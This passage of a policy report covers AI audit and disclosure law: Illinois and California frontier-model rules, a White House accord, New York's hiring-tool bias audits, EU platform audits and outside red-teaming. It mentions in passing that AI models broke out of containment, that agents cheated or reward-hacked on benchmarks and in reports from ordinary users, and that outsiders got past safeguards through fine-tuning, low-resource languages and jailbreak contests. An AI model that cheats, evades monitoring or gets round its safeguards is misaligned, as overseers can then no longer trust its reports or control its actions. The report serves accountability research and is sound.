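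Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded relied on phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave plenty of room for interpretation. An auditor would also have to interpret ambiguous sentences, like the one in OpenAI's framework that led to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so if it weakened the framework to pass the audit, anyone who compared the versions could see the change. The audited section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to check whether the company's public claims matched its evidence, which is a harder test than whether it held the meetings it promised.

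The company also makes the initial decision about what to redact. The Act allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The auditor does not have to approve the redactions or tell readers whether they matter. METR has done so voluntarily in its reviews of Anthropic, but an Illinois auditor bound by a strict confidentiality agreement might not be able to.

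State officials are better placed than the public, but perhaps only slightly. The company sends them the redacted report, and they can ask for access to the auditor's report, but this access is also "with redactions". Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the Act does not specify how. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in an investigation, and the company must keep an unredacted copy while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards. But an official who sees only the redacted version may not know there is anything to investigate.

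This arrangement is weaker than STREAM's, under which an independent body confirms that it has received the withheld details. Illinois could have come close to that by requiring the auditor to add one sentence on whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Auditors can still offer to add it, and a company that refused would find it awkward to explain why.

### When a misleading report breaks the law

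American consumer-protection and securities laws already ban some deceptive statements, mainly to protect buyers and investors. The state frontier laws add a ban on false or misleading safety claims. In Illinois, a frontier developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. California has the same ban, and New York's Attorney General will be able to sue over false statements too.

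The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so a blog post or an interview could also break it. The Act does not mention harm or reliance, so the Attorney General would presumably not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or was harmed by it.

Suppose a large developer writes in a system card that outside experts tested the biological safeguards on the released version of its model, when they actually tested an earlier version and the company changed the safeguards afterwards. A researcher who discovered this could complain publicly, but without the ban the company could ignore the complaint. The ban lets the Attorney General compare the claim with the company's records and ask a court for a penalty. The company might also be liable for breaking its framework if the framework had promised such a test.

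The ban is useful only against statements specific enough to be proved false. The card's claim about outside experts is either true or false, but nobody could prove that a company does not "take safety extremely seriously". Liability therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. The duty to summarise assessments and results counteracts this, because a company cannot avoid all risk by publishing nothing.

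The Illinois ban has an exception for company statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would not cover a claim that an executive knew was false. It also might not cover an executive who sincerely believed that the monitoring system recorded everything but had never asked anyone to check, because making the claim without checking may have been unreasonable.

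The ban exempts mistakes made honestly and with care. That would probably protect Anthropic's original count of three break-ins by its models, which it corrected after finding a fourth. This exemption seems right, because companies might stop publishing corrections if they were fined for every error they corrected.

The exception also covers many disputed judgements, which is a more serious gap. When a company describes the risk of losing control of its model as "very low", no accepted test could show that this is wrong. If experts disagree widely, a court may find almost any of their positions reasonable. Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to challenge, because it matched the company's private estimate. METR could fairly criticise the wording, but a prosecutor would have to show that it was materially misleading about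 catastrophic risk and fell outside the exception.

A compulsory audit could narrow this gap. Once an auditor has told a company in writing that its monitoring misses a third of dangerous actions, the company can hardly keep calling the monitoring comprehensive and claim good faith, because the audit report would be evidence of what the company knew and when. This is true even if the relevant page is never published, since the company must keep the unredacted report.

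Someone still has to discover a false statement, and under the Illinois Act only the Attorney General can decide to seek penalties for it. Private citizens have no right to sue under the Act. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a fine under it. The best evidence will often come from inside a company. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report violations to the state, and it requires companies to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

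EU law does less to stop companies misleading the public. The Commission can fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, but a provider could be penalised for a misleading sentence in a public summary only if it broke some other duty.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'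 AI development*).

The companies agreed to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

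None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, and the reports go to the board committee. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports the accord's claim that the four layers together will give the public confidence in the technology. But the public would have to base that confidence on knowing only that an audit had happened, which is the least informative kind of disclosure.

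The accord sets a better test than the Illinois law in one respect. Its auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended", while a company could satisfy most of the Illinois requirements by following its written procedures. But under the accord, "as intended" means as the company intended, so a monitoring system designed to check one action in a thousand could meet that standard and miss nearly everything.

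The original accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The roadmap is the only item that companies are expected to announce, and it will describe plans rather than results.

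Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for such complicated systems. A company that already works with METR or Accenture might name that firm, while one that does not could hire whichever firm was available, because the accord leaves the qualifications open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who can do the work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter qualifications that bring it business and exclude some competitors, but the complaint is accurate. Illinois at least bars financial interests and requires the auditor to publish its methods.

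The state bans on misleading statements make the accord a little less voluntary than it looks. A company can keep its auditor's report private, but if it announces that independent auditors found its controls sound, it is making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which California's Attorney General can already challenge. Quoting only the favourable parts of a mixed report could also be misleading. A company can avoid this risk by saying only that it has hired an auditor, as the accord asks.

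According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told the companies in October, when it started work, to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". These reports go to the task force, which is not the same as reporting to the public.

Another federal arrangement has been even less open. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models, but by September the administration had not released the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to release it and objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access. There may be good reasons to keep the results of such reviews secret, particularly if they involve weapons.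 The case for keeping the rules secret seems much weaker, because outsiders need them to judge whether a model that passed had faced a serious test.

### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 set up a process for identifying state policies to challenge and linked it to decisions about federal grants. A month later, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). States that regulate AI in ways the administration opposes therefore risk lawsuits and possibly the loss of federal grants.

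An executive order cannot repeal a state law; overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The White House (2026) has proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, but a proposal has no effect on SB 53 or similar laws in other states. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) was a discussion draft in June, not yet a bill. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. If Congress did that and also overrode the state laws, the public could lose the transparency reports and the Illinois audits, which would be replaced by reports that only a board committee reads.

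When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker presented it as a response to federal inaction. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the failure to do so, the Daily Herald reported.

Illinois law also lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's once its emergency management agency designates them. The agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that deals with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and is at least as strict on incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rules would also break Illinois law. The accord would not qualify as it stands, because none of its four layers covers reporting incidents to the government. A future federal law might, but the conditions do not expressly mention publishing the audit. A federal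 scheme with rigorous but confidential audits could therefore qualify, if Illinois officials judged it substantially equivalent.

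## What happened where publishing audits was made compulsory?

New York City began enforcing its audit law for hiring software in July 2023. Both that law and the European Union's audit rules for large online platforms are older than the Illinois law. Researchers have compared what New York employers published with what the city's law required, and their hardest problem was working out what it meant when an employer published nothing.

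### New York's law and the impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

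The audit reports an impact ratio for each group of candidates, calculated by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of one group and 28% of another, the second group's ratio is 28/40, or 0.70. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, the guideline pymetrics had promised to respect. Auditors calculate separate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

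The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants and 23 ratios, only one of which is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a selection rate 0.789 times that of white men. With so few people, one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Leaving out such small groups makes statistical sense, but some of the smallest minorities may never appear in an audit as a result.

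Many tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may differ from the score an employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit would not show this.

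The law requires an employer to publish a low ratio but not to act on it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. But other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use the ratio to help build a case.

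Employers with bad audits have a financial reason not to publish them. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client with a bad audit that breaking the law is safer than publishing.

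### Why a missing notice tells us so little

Wright's team tested the law about four months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might, by searching an employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. The students covered 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

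| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study does not show that the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit report broke the law. Some may not use such a tool at all, or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Others may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, or posted the report where the students did not find it.

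That last possibility matters most because employers make the decision themselves, and the city's definition gives them wide discretion. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives its score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives interviews 40% and the other two 30% each, so the law does not apply. An applicant would see the same test at both companies and could not tell which one had to notify them.

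A missing notice could therefore reflect either a violation or lawful conduct. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count how many employers complied, but not how many were required to. If 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean that 90% had complied with the publication duty. If 300 used one, the compliance rate would be 6%.

The researchers emailed employers through Consumer Reports, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, but had published an audit anyway, perhaps because that seemed safer than relying on its own reading of the law.

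Most of the reports that students found were tables of rates and ratios with little explanation, and Wright's team judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, but applicants can do that only if they find the report, understand it and have another job to apply for.

### Good results, and doubts about them

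Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright's team also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. This is what we would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

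In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure differs from the earlier result mostly because it counts audits with at least one low ratio, rather than individual ratios. In an audit with 23 ratios, like the city's example, a 2.3% chance of each ratio falling below 0.8 would give about a 42% chance that at least one does, if the ratios were independent. The later collection also included many more audits.

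Missing information may be a bigger problem than either count suggests. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 45% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, a ratio of 0.89. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and the ratio 0.59. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.33.

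Gerchick's team did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which unrealistically assigns all the unknown applicants to one group. When the team instead assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the share fell to 28%. DCWP forbids employers from filling in the missing data by having software guess applicants' race. The ban is reasonable, since the guesses could introduce errors, but it makes audits depend on applicants' willingness to answer.

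The rules also let several employers pool their data, even if they hire for different kinds of job, and pooling can hide discrimination. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two employers:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Office jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
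| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.89 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. An audit that pools results can look fine even if the tool selects Black applicants for office jobs at half the rate of white ones. Readers of New York audits often cannot check for this. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses.

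About 16% of the reports used test data rather than data from real applicants. Auditors can do this when an employer has too little data, and DCWP has set no requirements for the test data. Gerchick's team found fake scores that came from a random number generator. Because a random number generator treats every group alike on average, an audit of those scores would probably give good ratios however biased the tool was.

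Old reports were also hard to find, because employers and auditors sometimes replaced them with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. For the other 12, as with a missing notice, the employer may have skipped the audit or stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file every audit with the regulator, which would keep them all on one public page.

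Part of the difficulty is that the city left so much to the auditors. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules specify the calculations but not whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Auditors also decide what access to the algorithm they need and how to interpret the evidence. One auditor in Gerchick's collection reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

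### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public. To test this, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits to employers, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

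Fixing the helpline would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. The worst violators may therefore attract the fewest complaints. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not studied why.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor and where the employer had posted the results. Some of these might not have survived an investigation, but the gap is still large for two public bodies looking at the same documents.

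DCWP had taken those 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 were listed because they had published something. An employer that had illegally published nothing would not have been reviewed, so it was safer from scrutiny than one that had published a flawed report.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first reason is weak, because most violations may never lead to a complaint, and a department that relies on complaints would see little evidence of violations even if they were common.

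The department's leadership has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a more aggressive DCWP under Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has more money and staff, and a new research and analysis division. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

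More staff could make a difference if Levine uses them to question employers that publish nothing. An investigator who can demand an employer's hiring records can find out how much weight it gives a tool's score, which Wright's students could not do. But WilmerHale's warning is based on Levine's general approach to enforcement, and hiring tools are one of several priorities, alongside subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices.

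### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names each one, which avoids the problem of employers deciding whether a law applies to them. If TikTok published no audit, it would be clear that it had broken the law.

Each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, which include removing illegal content properly and explaining how it recommends posts. The company must also assess "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer any questions.

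For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one minor duty receives the same overall opinion as one that failed 20. Readers who want to compare companies therefore need to look at the individual conclusions.

If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends specific changes. The company then has a month to write an audit implementation report stating what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must justify doing so and describe any alternative it has chosen. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) treats this cycle of audit, correction and re-evaluation as central to how the Act holds platforms accountable. The process meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability better than Local Law 144 does, because the company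 has to explain itself, whereas an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.70 without explaining it.

The company must first send the audit report and its reply to the Commission and a national regulator without undue delay, then publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. For example, a platform that receives its auditor's report on 28 August has until late September to write its reply and until 28 November to publish both documents. Publishing them together is fair to the company because the public can read its answer alongside the criticism, but the delay also gives it up to three months to prepare for bad publicity.

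The company's own risk assessment comes out at the same time, by which point it can be badly out of date. The first platforms to come under the Act assessed their risks around August 2023, but the public couldn't read the results until November 2024, and a recommendation algorithm can change many times in 15 months.

A platform can remove confidential information from the public version, along with details that would weaken its security, endanger the public or harm users. It must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for each removal. Regulators can therefore read the removed text and challenge the redaction, which the Illinois law does not guarantee.

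The hardest part of the audit is deciding what counts as compliance. The impact ratio is crude, but two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. Even so, 54% of the audits in Gerchick's collection had a ratio above 1, which the city's formula does not allow. No comparable formula exists for judging whether a platform has diligently assessed its effect on elections. One auditor might confirm that the platform held the right meetings and wrote a document covering every required risk. Another might create test accounts and record what the platform recommended to them in the weeks before a vote. Both could report a positive conclusion, but the second auditor's would be far more informative.

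*Doing Audits Right?* examines how auditors could use samples of content to test such claims, and calls the framework ambiguous in several respects. The Commission has issued detailed rules to narrow the differences. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a draft that told auditors to consider how likely a breach was, how likely the platform's controls were to miss it, and how likely the auditor was to miss it. These ideas come from financial auditing. They help an auditor decide where to look hardest, but they don't define a good risk assessment.

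Before any platform had published an audit, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) anticipated another weakness. It argued that platforms should publish the methods behind their risk assessments as well as the results, including their hypotheses, measures and findings from internal experiments. Platforms constantly run experiments that show two groups of users different versions of a feature. If one version led teenagers to watch twice as much harmful material, that result would be better evidence than several pages of reassurance, but outsiders cannot ask for it if they don't know the experiment took place.

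An AI chatbot is subject to these audits only if the Commission has named it or a service it is part of. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been on the list since April 2023, so the AI-written answers in their results are part of an audited service. A separate chatbot is a harder case because legislators wrote the Act before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. But the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision, not when the service passes the threshold.

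### Comparing the two laws

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The Commission, using a threshold of 45 million users |
| Who sets the standard | The city sets the calculations but no pass mark | The Act sets broad duties, and the auditor judges whether the platform met them |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer, or the company that sells the tool | The platform |
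| Who gets the report | Anyone who finds it on the employer's website | Regulators first and in full, then the public |
| What must follow a bad result | Nothing | A written reply, with changes or reasons for refusing them |

Using a published threshold or list to decide which organisations a law covers seems clearly better for accountability. The Illinois law for AI developers also uses thresholds, based on computing power and revenue, which outsiders can at least estimate. New York could not easily have done the same, because so many employers buy hiring software and its importance depends on how each one uses it. It could instead have required employers to disclose when they use such software but consider it outside the law, and to explain why. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' current discretion "unfettered".

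Both laws let the audited company, or its supplier, choose and pay the auditor. New York bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but DCWP does not approve auditors. The EU also bars firms that have recently sold the platform related services, forbids fees that depend on the result, and makes a platform change its auditor after ten years. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors can still hope to be hired again the next year. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found both regulated firms and their outside auditors reported false data.

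The two laws also differ in who is supposed to act on the report. New York relies heavily on job seekers, who have little time and cannot demand an explanation. In Europe, the Commission can question the platform, open an investigation and fine it up to 6% of its global annual turnover. The Commission must establish a breach through its own procedure before imposing a fine, so a negative audit opinion is not enough. But it starts with the full report and the platform's written explanations, whereas an investigator in New York may first have to find out whether an audit exists.

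## How do flaws found by uninvited outsiders reach the public?

The Cornell students who searched for New York's bias audits did not need permission. Testing an AI developer's model uninvited is riskier because the tester usually needs an account, which the developer can close.

### What invited testers miss

SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. After a launch, millions of people use a model in ways that no small team has time to try, and the developer keeps changing its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outsiders found in released systems. Some safeguards failed when users wrote in languages with little training data. Customers could remove others by training the model further through the developer's interface, without the developer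 noticing.

Developers also decide whom to invite. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such research. It probably understates the problem because it leaves out anyone who was put off entirely.

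Outsiders can run some tests with only the finished product, as the Gender Shades audit of face recognition did with commercial systems, without their makers' help. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, investigated the image generator Midjourney with the writer Gary Marcus and found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used in the investigation without warning or explanation.

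Ordinary users find flaws by accident. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. The compilers have not verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the numbers cannot show how often agents misbehave. The reports can still help researchers find failures worth testing for.

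### From a private report to a public one

Coordinated flaw disclosure comes from software security. A researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to the company, which acknowledges the report and starts work on a fix. The researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and can then publish them. Confidentiality protects users while the company works, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

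This process works well for a bug in one company's program, but AI flaws often affect several companies at once, because a trick that gets past one model may work on others and many businesses build products on the same model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that researchers send a standard flaw report to a coordination centre, according to the summary in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The centre would tag the report and forward it to everyone who subscribes to those tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for instance, and a government agency to flaws that affect cybersecurity.

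A researcher would then have to write one report instead of finding the right contact at a dozen companies. But each additional recipient could leak the attack before anyone has fixed it, so the centre would need to limit who could subscribe to the most dangerous reports.

A standard report is particularly useful for AI because models don't behave the same way every time. If an attack works in 5% of attempts, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and may conclude that the researcher was mistaken. The report therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

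An AI flaw is also harder to fix completely than a software bug. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code, but after a developer trains a model to refuse one prompt, a reworded version may still work. If the flaw is reduced but not gone after 90 days, the researcher can publish the prompt's success rate without the prompt itself.

The company may not agree that there is a flaw. If an outsider reports that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Marathi than in English, a security team could reasonably send the report to another department, because nobody has broken into anything. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that companies' protections for researchers mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Researchers who tested for hate speech or misinformation were often breaking the terms of service.

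### Would a safe harbor protect the testers?

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues treat these as two separate commitments because a researcher protected from lawsuits could still lose the account needed for the work.

The legal commitment mainly concerns two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Journalists also have reason to worry, because when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking.

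Under the technical commitment, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It could let universities or non-profits decide who counts as a researcher, as the University of Michigan already does for some of Meta's social media data. Companies unwilling to share that decision could offer an open appeals process instead.

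One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who stole user data or published a dangerous exploit too early would lose it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the event, but it is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that sees an account asking for help with a weapon has to decide what to do before it knows who is asking. Approving researchers in advance would solve much of that problem, but it would bring back some of the gatekeeping the proposal is meant to remove.

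A company's promise cannot prevent a criminal prosecution either. Generating some kinds of image is illegal in certain countries even as a test, so governments would have to protect testers from prosecution.

### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. At that time, Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbors but kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A safe harbor on those terms offers little protection to someone about to publish an embarrassing result. Companies can rewrite their terms at any time, so those in force in March 2024 are a poor guide to what a researcher would risk now.

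The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to part of this idea. They promise to give some independent evaluators access for monitoring released models, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A signatory normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, which is much shorter than the usual 90 days. But signatories decide which applicants get this access, and researchers they turn down have to rely on the ordinary terms of service.

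Bug bounties give outsiders permission to look for flaws and pay them for those they report, but may stop them from publishing. In September 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but an agreement that also covers the findings stops a researcher from telling customers that the safeguards failed. Bounties would do more for accountability if, after a fixed period, companies let participants publish the kind of flaw they found and how often the attack worked.

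### Opening the test to the public

Public red-teaming exercises give outsiders permission to attack models for a limited time. The DEF CON event in August 2023 had more than 2,200 participants and was, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

Kennedy and colleagues describe three later pilots, all held in 2024. The first, part of NIST's ARIA programme, was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. In the second, the exercise at the CAMLIS security conference for which no report was ever published, two teams attacked office software and other products, looking for six categories of risk from NIST's list. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for bias in nine countries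 and languages.

These designs address a weakness of testing by a developer's staff, who may not recognise an insult or stereotype from another culture. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can deliver "meaningful results", but their paper gives almost no figures for any of the three pilots. Several of these researchers worked for Humane Intelligence, which helped organise all three. Singapore's exercise produced data for new tests, which suggests that it was useful to the government, though outsiders cannot judge how useful.

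Gray Swan's public contests are larger, and it publishes more numbers about them. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people attacked anonymised models for prizes. They made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. A developer that hired one participant at random would therefore learn very little about its model if that person's attacks failed.

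### A ranking that continues after launch

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results whether or not the developer likes them. By early December it had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Its cheating benchmark covers 20 models, with rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The tracker also shows changes between versions, such as a fall in cheating from 14.1% of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

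A company choosing an agent can use this ranking to rule out the worst candidates, but would be unwise to pick the winner without looking further, because the published rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first would be a bad choice for a buyer whose work resembled the scenario it cheated in. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check for this.

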